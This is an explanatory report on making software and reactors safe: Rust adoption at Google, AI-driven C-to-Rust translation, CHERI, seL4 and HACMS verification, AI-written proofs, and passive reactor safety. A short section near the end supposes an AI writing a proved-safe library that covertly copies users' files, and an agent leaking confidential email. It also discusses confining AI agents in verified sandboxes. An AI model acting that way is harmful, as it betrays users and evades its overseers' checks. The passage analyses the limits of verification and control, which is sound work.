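Google has published the best data on the effects of changing languages in a large project. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In 2025 the share fell below 20%. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink merely because other vulnerabilities became more common.

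*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines.

Rust also seemed to make development faster. Changes to Rust code needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. By 2025 Google's own engineers were adding slightly more net lines of Rust than C++ to Android. If these figures are right, Google gained rather than lost capability by writing new code in Rust.

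The comparison has several weaknesses. Google, which promotes Rust, produced the figures itself. It compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of engineers, but the engineers did not choose their languages at random. C++ changes may more often involve old, complicated components where mistakes are likely in any language, which would exaggerate Rust's advantage in the review and rollback figures.

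The density figure is more robust, though it also favours Rust, because people have had less time to find bugs in newer code. Even if another 100 memory vulnerabilities were hidden in Android's Rust, the density would be about 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the historical figure for C and C++. The choice of components is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Old code grows safer

Google wrote new Android code in memory-safe languages and left most of the existing code in place. It relied partly on the fact that older code tends to become safer as people find and fix its bugs.

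Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden memory bugs, engineers find and fix a fifth of them each year, and new C++ code adds 200 a year. The total stays at 1,000. If engineers instead write all new code in Rust, and it adds no memory bugs, about 328 are left after five years, without anyone rewriting the old code in Rust. Android's reported memory vulnerabilities fell by more than three-quarters in five years, slightly faster than in this example, although its engineers were still adding some C++. Other defences probably helped.

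Switching therefore takes much less work than it first appears, because a team can leave most of its old code alone. SecurityWeek reports that Google's engineers recommend Rust for new code and for the riskiest existing code, with a thin layer of Rust to connect it to the rest. In Chrome, Google has used Rust to replace the C and C++ code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON data, all of which may come from an attacker.

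The strategy works best on software that changes a lot. A pump controller that nobody has updated in fifteen years gets no new Rust, and few people may be looking for its bugs. Old code can also contain serious flaws that previous reviewers missed. Google (2024) reported that tests written by AI had found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Such tools help defenders fix old code faster, but attackers can use them too.

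### Advice from Washington

The American government has promoted memory-safe languages mostly through advice. In December 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners urged software makers to publish roadmaps for adopting them, while conceding that some of these languages might require more work up front. The White House encouraged the same shift in 2024, and CISA and the National Security Agency issued further guidance in 2025.

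The guidance came with no subsidy or penalty, so it changed little for companies that were content with C. It may have helped engineers who already wanted to switch languages persuade their managers. But Google had changed its approach to Android in 2019, years before the guidance appeared, and the gains in speed it reported gave other companies a stronger reason to follow than any official recommendation did.

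Advice also doesn't pay for rewriting old code. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), DARPA's programme to address this problem. It started in June 2025 with six teams. One team, led from four American and British universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

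Tools that mechanically translate C into Rust have existed for years, but they mark nearly all of the code unsafe, so the translation adds little safety. TRACTOR aims to produce safe code that people can read and maintain, along with evidence that the new program does the same job as the old one. Wallach considers the evidence harder to produce than the translation, partly because old programs often have poor tests and no specification apart from their own code.

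The problem can arise even in a tiny program, such as one of Wallach's examples, which greets the user by a name typed on the command line. If the user types nothing, a mechanical translation crashes, just as the C program can. A careful human translation prints a greeting with no name, which is better but not strictly equivalent to what the C program does.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the teams, runs the C and Rust programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Okhravi and colleagues call this "an empirical, test-based notion of correctness, not a formal one". Counting unsafe operations is also inconclusive. One team's software produced a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper repeated the whole function in unsafe code and never called the safe version.

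By September 2026 the laboratory had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects. Wallach had said earlier in the year it was too soon to call any team a winner. TRACTOR's tests may matter more than its translators, because commercial AI models have advanced so quickly since the program began.

### AI and the cost of rewriting

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, into Rust. He had written Bun in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun had many use-after-free bugs. Rust's second rule prevents one group of these bugs, in which a user's code could make Bun rearrange a table in memory while other code still held addresses inside it.

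Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of the model. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others, which saw only that change, looked for mistakes. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the work by hand, and says the team would never have attempted that.

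The new version fixed 128 bugs and was 2 to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. The translation also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team then fixed. In one case, Claude made a table too small, which exposed an old mistake it had copied from the Zig code. The Zig version for Mac and Linux was compiled without bounds checks to make it faster, so it would have written past the end of the table, while the Rust version stopped.

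Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both had an interest in a good result. But Anthropic also relied on the Rust version, which it adopted in June for its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) found evidence of the change by inspecting an installed copy.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate for translation. Its tests made more than a million checks on some systems, and they were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. A company with a 30-year-old C program and few tests could buy a translation for a similar price per line but would have much less reason to trust the result. The 31 cents excludes the cost of building the tests and supervising the work.

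Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, shows that weak checks can pass faulty translations. Of 34 translation systems that used language models, 11 had released runnable versions of both the original C and their Rust. Hassnain found faulty translations from all 11, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had passed 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would reveal the fault.

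One of the C functions calculates n(2n − 1), which is 15 when n is 3. The Rust translation calculates n², which is 9. The system recorded that this translation had passed a model checker, a tool that can prove properties for every input within set limits. But as configured, the checker never reached the line that compared the two answers.

Many of these systems were research prototypes, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. Google's security team has replaced the C code in giflib, an image library, with AI-translated Rust that runs about as fast. The team compared the two versions on large numbers of generated inputs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the work still needed human oversight.

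The compiler enforces memory safety in safe Rust whether a person or a model wrote the code, so a buyer doesn't have to trust whoever translated the code to know it is memory-safe. Showing that the program still does its job requires good tests or a proof, and AI may eventually make proofs affordable by writing them. For now, AI has reduced the cost of rewriting code much more than the cost of showing that the new code is correct.

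### Britain's bet on hardware

Another option is to leave old C code alone and change the chip. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the American institute SRI, stores extra information with every memory address, including the limits of the block it refers to. In the missile launcher example, the address of the eight tube records would carry their limits, so the processor would stop a C program from marking a ninth tube as empty. Use-after-free bugs need an extra step. The limits of a freed block still look valid, so the system has to find old addresses that point to it and cancel them.

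Developers can often keep most of their C code and recompile it, but they need new chips to run it on. Britain tried to create a market for such chips through Digital Security by Design, a programme that ran from 2019 to 2025. UKRI, the national research funder, put in £70 million at first and £13.5 million later. It counted £270 million of investment from industry, more than twice the £117 million that UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) says it had expected at the start.

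Uptake has been much weaker than investment. The innovation agency Digital Catapult worked with 51 small companies, offering access to Arm's experimental Morello board and £15,000 to those that qualified. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption* describes a 2026 study that found most organisations were still using prototypes, development boards or early microcontrollers. *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) ranks chips as the main obstacle, especially chips that can run Linux, followed by standards and the supply chain.

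These obstacles reinforce each other. Chip makers want customers before they invest in a new design, while customers want chips and software before they commit. Ravishankar (2026) concludes in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* that chip makers, equipment manufacturers, infrastructure owners and regulators all have to act together. By contrast, a team can adopt Rust for one component without this coordination.

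CHERI also has a weaker rival that is already on sale. Apple's iPhone 17 and newest Macs use memory tagging, which gives each block of memory and each address a 4-bit label and stops the program if they don't match. With only 16 possible labels, a stray address with a random label would pass the check about one time in 16, so tagging makes an attack much harder but doesn't guarantee to stop it. The UK government's *CHERI Adoption and Diffusion Research Main Report* describes phones as unlikely to adopt CHERI soon, because a few operating systems and one chip architecture dominate the market.

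CHERI has better prospects in small embedded devices. Microsoft released a CHERI design for them in 2023, and the British programme has funded SCI Semiconductor to build commercial chips from it. CHERI could still win a niche there, but it had not done so by the time its main funding programme ended.

### Objections to Rust

Critics of Rust point out that its memory-safety guarantee holds only if the code in unsafe blocks is correct. About 4% of the Rust in both Android and Bun is in these blocks. During the Bun translation, one of Claude's drafts freed memory that a C library was still using. The compiler accepted the draft, but the copies of Claude reviewing it caught the mistake. Miri, the main tool for detecting such errors as a program runs, cannot check code in other languages, as McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024) explain in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function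 Boundaries in Rust Libraries*.

Even Rust programmers who never write an unsafe block depend on unsafe blocks written by others. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries, some of which safe code could trigger. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) describes an open project to prove that the library has no such bugs, but the library contains about 34,000 functions and a new version comes out every six weeks.

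The objection is correct, but the risk seems small in practice. Four per cent of Android's Rust is about 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for Google's C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Unsafe blocks are also easy to search for, so reviewers can concentrate on them, whereas in C they have to suspect every line.

Retraining is a burden, especially for a small company whose engineers have spent their careers on C. Google's experience suggests the burden is mostly temporary. Rust's advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep thinks this was because the Android team had gained experience with the language. But Google can afford courses and specialists that many companies can't. Manufacturers of safety-critical equipment also need tools their regulators will accept. Several suppliers already sell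 Rust compilers qualified for cars, but Wallach lists qualification for aviation and rail only among future plans.

The last objection is that C++ can be made safe enough without a new language. Companies can turn on bounds checks in its standard library, ban its riskiest features and harden the allocator, the software that hands out memory. These measures make sense for the billions of lines of C++ that nobody will translate soon, and Google uses many of them. The one memory-safety bug that nearly shipped in Google's Rust code, an overflow in an image decoder, could not have been exploited on phones with Android's hardened allocator.

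But bounds checks do not stop use-after-free bugs, and rules about which code should free memory are hard to enforce when the compiler cannot check them. Sumner considered C++ for Bun and rejected it for this reason, noting that Google's C++ style guide is 31,000 words long and still depends largely on reviewers to catch violations.

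## Proved software from seL4 to AI-written proofs

The highest class in the Orange Book required a proof of a system's design but not of its code. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a code-level proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, so few companies could afford one like it. By late 2026 AI models were writing much longer proofs about ordinary software, and verification seemed to have become cheap.

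### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a microkernel. It does only the jobs that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. File systems and most device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Klein (2009) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language.

The team wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, then proved that the C code always follows it. The proof rules out crashes and memory errors in the code it covers. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues add proofs that the kernel enforces its access rules and controls the flow of information between programs.

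Suppose a drug pump runs its dosing program and a web server for nurses on the same chip. On seL4, each program holds capabilities, which are tokens for the memory and message channels it may use. If the web server has no capability for the dosing program's memory and no way to get one, an attacker who takes over the server cannot overwrite the dose, whatever requests they send to the kernel. But if the pump's designer gave the server that capability by mistake, the kernel would still be working correctly when it let the attacker access that memory.

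The proof also has limits inside the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, did not verify the assembly code or the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine. It assumed that the hardware worked and, at first, that the compiler did too. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matched the C code. The seL4 project still tests the parts that it assumes are correct in its proofs.

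An experiment on CompCert, the verified C compiler that Airbus considered, shows why those parts need testing. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were only in an unproved part and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found none in the proved part after six years of processor time, although they found bugs in the equivalent part of every other compiler they tested.

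### The cost in work and speed

NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, employed the seL4 team. The team estimated that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it took 11. Another nine person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long in 2009, and Fisher and colleagues later put it at about 480,000, or 48 lines for every line of C. The team proved three or four lines of C per person per working day, about the same rate as specialists in the Orange Book era, though it proved much more about each line.

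The kernel lost little speed. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so its designers focus on how long one message takes. seL4 needed 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 needed by OKL4, a similar kernel without a proof. The team achieved this by adding a shortcut for the most common kind of message, which they also proved correct. Fisher and colleagues argue that verified code is not inherently slow. Each shortcut needs more proof, so researchers tend to stop adding them once the program is fast enough. In their list of verified programs, a file system ran at 80% of the speed of its unverified counterpart, while some cryptographic code was as fast as OpenSSL.

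These figures compare seL4 with another microkernel, not with Linux, which keeps its drivers and file systems inside the kernel and so needs fewer messages. For most users, the bigger penalty is probably the missing features, because a company that chooses seL4 has to find or build much of what Linux already includes.

### Attacks on a verified helicopter

The existence of seL4 and CompCert helped persuade DARPA to fund HACMS, a programme to build software without exploitable bugs for quadcopters, helicopters and cars. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* describes a "clean-slate" approach in which tools would generate code from specifications.

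DARPA also paid a team of professional attackers, who described themselves as "the voice of the offense" in their final report for the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017). They had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code and design documents. Before the researchers changed anything, the attackers could take control of a quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, most of it generated from languages that produce only memory-safe programs. They proved that the aircraft ignored any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and failed to break in. The new software still lacked about a fifth of the original's navigation by GPS waypoints, so verification had meant giving up some capability, at least for a time.

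The next version of the quadcopter was no longer built entirely from scratch. It ran Linux and unverified camera software in one compartment and its critical software in another, with seL4 keeping them apart. This time the attackers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not get out of the compartment or affect the flying. They also failed against Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, whose software had a similar design. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

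This was a severe test, but it excluded physical access, hardware attacks and radio jamming, and six weeks of failed attempts do not prove that an attack is impossible. The account also comes from people who worked on the programme. The most useful result was that the researchers protected the aircraft without verifying all its software, which makes the method much more affordable for existing systems.

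### What happened after HACMS

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, and that contractors would then use the same skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. In the programme's last phase, researchers studied how to apply the tools to ground robots, military trucks, ships' control systems, weapons and satellites. DARPA now says the tools have spread to parts of the American government and to defence and commercial companies, but this doesn't show how many products use them. Fisher and colleagues give no budget for the programme, so its value for money is hard to judge.

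Congress responded with a clause in a defence act, quoted by Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, that directed the Pentagon to study the methods of HACMS and similar programmes. The clause created no customers for these methods, so manufacturers could still refuse to use them without penalty. They had reasons to refuse, since formal verification delayed products and needed rare skills. One 2006 estimate put the number of experts in formal methods at fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Fisher and colleagues thought verification might become a good investment if software companies in some industries had to pay for the damage their bugs caused, but most companies did not have to.

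HACMS showed that the method worked and led to its adoption in a niche, but did not change how most companies wrote software. The main obstacle was the cost of skilled labour, which AI has since reduced.

### How a model's proof can be trustworthy

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a proof is broken down into a long series of small steps that must each follow one of a fixed set of rules. A language model suggests steps, and a small program, the checker, accepts or rejects them. If the checker rejects a step, the model uses the error message to try again.

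Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model can "hallucinate nonsense" without doing harm, because the checker will reject it. People have to trust the checker but not the model. A checker may contain bugs, though, and a model that makes millions of attempts might stumble on one, so it helps to run important proofs through several independent checkers.

The models improved quickly. When the coding tool Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the tool could finish many difficult steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". Galois had built some of the HACMS software, so it knew how much work such proofs usually took.

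### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass the generated data to it.

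The researchers converted these tests into specifications automatically. A fuzz test checks that a program survives the inputs somebody has tried, while the new specification required it to survive every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each of 239 test programs had to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code).

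The difference between testing and proof matters most for rare inputs. A library might overflow its memory only when an eight-byte field in a file has one particular value. At 10,000 tests a second, running as many random tests as the field has possible values would take about 58 million years. Real fuzzers use better methods than random choice, but they still miss cases like this. A proof has to cover every value, so an attempt to prove the library safe would fail at that one and point to the bug.

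OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total as about 180 million lines of Rocq, roughly 375 times the length of the seL4 proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

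Absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved, because a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy it. The researchers did prove stronger properties of a few programs. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, meets the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers compared it with the standard interpreter by running both on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of them, and the rest were known edge cases.

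Anthropic sells Claude and Theorem sells verification, so both gain from a good result. This conflict of interest matters less than in most company studies, because a checker decides whether each proof is valid. It could still have affected which libraries the companies chose and how they presented the cost.

Nobody had to rewrite a library or slow it down to get these proofs. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because experts had to study it to work out what it was supposed to do. Here, the properties to prove came from the libraries' fuzz tests, and Claude did the tedious work.

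### Who checks the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the choice of models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with this work, but good evidence supports their view. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in about 38 of 290 machine-checked files behind OpenAI's mathematics papers, the checker had accepted a proof of something other than the theorem the paper claimed.

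Mathematicians can often catch this by reading the theorem. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines long, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. Software specifications are often much longer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on 26,000 lines of specification and processor model that people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 260 hours to check those 26,000 lines, which is a lot of work for most software companies but far less than writing the proof by hand.

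Even a short rule can leave something out. For example, if a sorting rule requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model can suggest rules and look for gaps in them, but someone who knows what the software is for has to decide whether the rules are enough.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries that there will be too many proofs for experts to check. Other researchers found bugs in seL4 and CompCert by reviewing them closely and building on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far too much to review this way. He wants developers to name the properties they have verified instead of calling the whole program verified. It also makes sense for buyers to ask which properties were verified, since the word "verified" alone doesn't specify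 them.

### What the hardware model leaves out

Anthropic and Theorem proved their results for RISC-V, an open processor design with comparatively simple instructions. Most phones use Arm processors and most servers use x86, so most people don't run the exact programs in the study. Fixing a bug in the source code helps every version, but the proof does not automatically carry over to versions for other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V. AI models did much of that work with guidance from experts.

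The study also left out hardware faults, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts), and programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time. Threads are difficult because their steps can interleave in many orders. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and a bug may appear in just one of them.

This restriction may not last. Kaashoek (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching kernel, that covers every interleaving of eight processor cores, along with interrupts and power cuts. The proof still relies on a model of the processor and the devices, so it may not apply to a real chip that behaves differently.

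Bugs do turn up at these boundaries. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved without help. jmason (2026) quotes the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. In 105 million runs, the testing found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

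### When the code changes

Software changes constantly, and a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. Proof assistants can replay an old proof and show where it breaks, so developers don't have to start again. Proofs about compiled programs are probably more fragile than proofs about source code, because a small edit can make the compiler rearrange many instructions.

A model can make the repairs, but then the software's owner depends on the model. *libshrincs* (2026), which describes a cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, warns against relying on one company's proprietary model to maintain such a library's proofs. Its developer had not yet tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do the job. If they can, a library's owner can change suppliers. Otherwise, the owner may have to pay whatever the company charges or let the proofs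 go out of date.

Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes the current price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as subsidised and expects it to rise. A company that adopts proofs now therefore risks paying more later. Hardly anyone could have afforded 180 million lines of handwritten proof, so AI has made some verification much cheaper, but mainly for properties that are easy to state.

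### Investors arrive

Private investors now think companies will pay for software verification. The largest recent deal was $70 million for &Truth, a company founded early in 2026 that plans to release its basic libraries free (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million. It began after a compiler bug let thieves take more than $60 million from cryptocurrency exchanges, and its first paying customer, Curve, was one of those exchanges (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*). The British research funder ARIA has also redirected money to proof tools.

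Curve is a natural early customer, because it has lost money to a bug that a proof might have prevented. Companies whose bugs mostly hurt other people have less reason to buy. Investment shows that investors expect demand, but only renewals and repeat orders will show that customers find the proofs worth paying for.

### Proving an AI's work is not proving the AI

Although Claude has proved that certain test programs cannot crash, nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude itself. Each program had a precise rule to meet and typically contained about 18,000 machine instructions. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a precise specification of "does no serious harm" to check them against.

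A proof lets people use code from a model they don't trust, but it guarantees only the properties in the specification. A model could write an image library that is proved never to crash but still copies the user's files to a stranger whenever it opens a particular picture. An AI agent with access to a company's email can also leak a confidential document without writing any code.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes another kind of proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a response came from the model a provider had committed to. A customer could use it to check that nobody had substituted a cheaper model or tampered with the answer on the way, but it wouldn't show whether the answer was honest.

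Verified software can also confine an AI system without proving anything about the system itself, much as seL4 confined the attackers on the quadcopter. Fonseca notes that Theorem has proved that a sandbox built on xv6 keeps the programs inside it isolated. Confinement works well when a program has little need to affect anything outside the sandbox. But people want AI agents to send messages, change files and spend money, and each permission gives the agent a way to do harm without breaking out.

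## Passively safe nuclear reactors

The software in the earlier cases was easier to verify because people could prove properties of it. Nobody can prove a whole nuclear reactor safe in that way, but engineers can design one so that heat loss and thermal expansion end certain accidents without pumps, electricity or operators. This approach, called passive safety, makes a reactor easier to check because an outside analyst can calculate how fast a mass of graphite loses heat more confidently than they can estimate the chance that every pump, valve and backup generator will work during an accident.

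Governments have spent decades on two passively safe designs, one cooled by liquid sodium and the other with its fuel held in graphite balls. Tests on working reactors have supported the main safety claim for each, but almost all the world's nuclear electricity still comes from reactors cooled by water.

### Heat after shutdown

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. Operators or automatic systems can stop the reaction in seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, an emergency shutdown called a scram. But the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day.

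A large nuclear power station produces about 3,000 MW of heat, which it turns into 1,000 MW of electricity. An hour after shutdown it still produces 30 MW of heat, enough to boil away 48 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel is eventually uncovered and melts. Conventional pressurised water reactors therefore need power for their cooling pumps, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, and the fuel melted in three reactors that had already shut down.

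### A core that cools without help

The fuel in a pebble-bed reactor is a heap of graphite balls, each 6 cm across. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, says that each ball contains 10,000 to 20,000 specks of uranium fuel coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. Helium flows between the balls and carries the heat to a steam generator. If the helium stops flowing, heat can still pass from ball to ball and out through the wall of the reactor vessel, as long as the core doesn't produce too much of it.

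The HTR-PM, a Chinese pebble-bed plant, produces about 3.2 MW per cubic metre of core, which POWER Magazine reports is about a thirtieth of the figure for a commercial pressurised water reactor. Suppose that the core is an upright cylinder 3 metres wide. A day after shutdown, each cubic metre produces 0.5% of 3.2 MW, or 16 kW. A slice of the core one metre high has a volume of 7.1 cubic metres and a side surface of 9.4 square metres, so each square metre has to lose

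16 × 7.1 ÷ 9.4 = 12 kW.

A black surface radiates that much at about 400°C, which steel can withstand. Each square metre of surface on a water reactor's core of the same width would have to lose 360 kW, which would require a temperature of about 1,300°C, close to the melting point of steel. The fuel inside would be even hotter.

The pebble bed produces more heat than this during the first few hours, but its graphite can absorb the excess, warming slowly. The core's width matters as well as its power density. If the core were twice as wide, each square metre of its side would have to lose twice as much heat, and heat from the middle would have further to travel.

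Passive cooling therefore greatly limits a reactor's output. A pebble-bed core produces about 3% as much power as a water reactor's core of the same volume, and designers can't make up the difference by building one much larger core. Dong (2025) writes in *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* that they usually limit each reactor to about 200 MW of heat to keep it passively safe. Matching a station that produces 3,000 MW of heat would take fifteen reactors, each with its own vessel, steam generator and helium blower. Dong, who works at the institute that developed the HTR-PM, recommends connecting several identical modules to shared turbines to improve the economics.

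### How water got ahead

In the early 1950s the US Navy was developing a reactor for submarines, and it wanted a small, powerful core. It chose pressurised water for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The same programme then directed construction of America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport, which opened in 1957.

In a 1990 study of lock-in, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this naval work gave water-cooled reactors a head start, which American subsidies and sales abroad then extended before anyone had properly tried the alternatives. According to a later analysis in Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and water-cooled reactors came to dominate instead largely because of factors outside the technology.

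Understanding Society (2018), a social science blog, goes further than the evidence allows when it says lock-in blocked reactors that were "both safer and more economical". A reader who had worked in the nuclear industry replied that the blog was massively understating the difficulty. The economics of the alternatives are certainly doubtful. Thomas (2011), in *The Pebble Bed Modular Reactor*, counts half a century of failed attempts to turn high-temperature gas-cooled reactors into a commercial product. *Political Designs*, a history of two reactors in postwar France, shows that national politics also influenced the choice of reactor.

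Britain's state-owned electricity industry kept ordering gas-cooled reactors long after most countries had chosen water-cooled ones. It built 14 of its second design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, many of them late and over budget, and then bought an American-designed pressurised water reactor for Sizewell. The British gas-cooled reactors were not pebble beds, and by then there was far more experience with water reactors worldwide. Even so, a guaranteed home market had not made gas cooling competitive. The Navy's choice probably explains why water got ahead, but it is less clear that the rivals would have won with equal support.

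### The EBR-II tests

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, run by Argonne National Laboratory for the US government. It produced 62.5 MW of heat and 20 MW of electricity. Its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. Argonne's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002) explains that water in a typical reactor must be kept at 100 to 150 times atmospheric pressure to stop it boiling. Sodium at normal pressure boils at about 900°C, and EBR-II's coolant normally ran at about 500°C, so the pool could absorb a lot of heat without boiling.

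EBR-II could also reduce its own power. Its metal fuel expands when it gets hotter, which moves the uranium nuclei apart and makes neutrons less likely to hit them. The sodium and steel around the fuel expand too, so more neutrons escape from the core. Both effects slow the chain reaction.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that sodium normally leaves the core 100°C hotter than it enters, and that each extra degree cuts the power by 1% of its full value. The pumps then fail, leaving only natural circulation, at 5% of the normal flow. If the power stayed the same, the sodium would leave 2,000°C hotter than it entered. But if P is the new power as a fraction of full power, the temperature rise is 100 × P ÷ 0.05, or 2,000P, and so

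P = 1 − 0.01 × (2,000P − 100).

This gives P = 0.095, so the reactor settles at under a tenth of its full power. The sodium leaves 190°C hotter than it entered, only 90°C above normal.

*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how Argonne tested passive safety in its EBR-II reactor on 3 April 1986. With the reactor at full power, engineers cut the electricity to the pumps and disabled the automatic emergency shutdowns that would normally respond to a loss of flow. The reactor's power fell without control rods being inserted, and nothing was damaged. Later that day, the engineers returned the reactor to full power and stopped the flow that carried heat away from the sodium pool. The reactor again shut down by itself. Planchon, who led the tests, recalled that the temperature settled near its normal level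 within ten minutes.

The team had spent two years working up to these tests. It had run 19 loss-of-flow tests without a scram, starting at about a sixth of full power, and had compared each result with a computer prediction before moving to a harder test. The results are unusually good evidence for a safety claim because the predictions were made before the tests.

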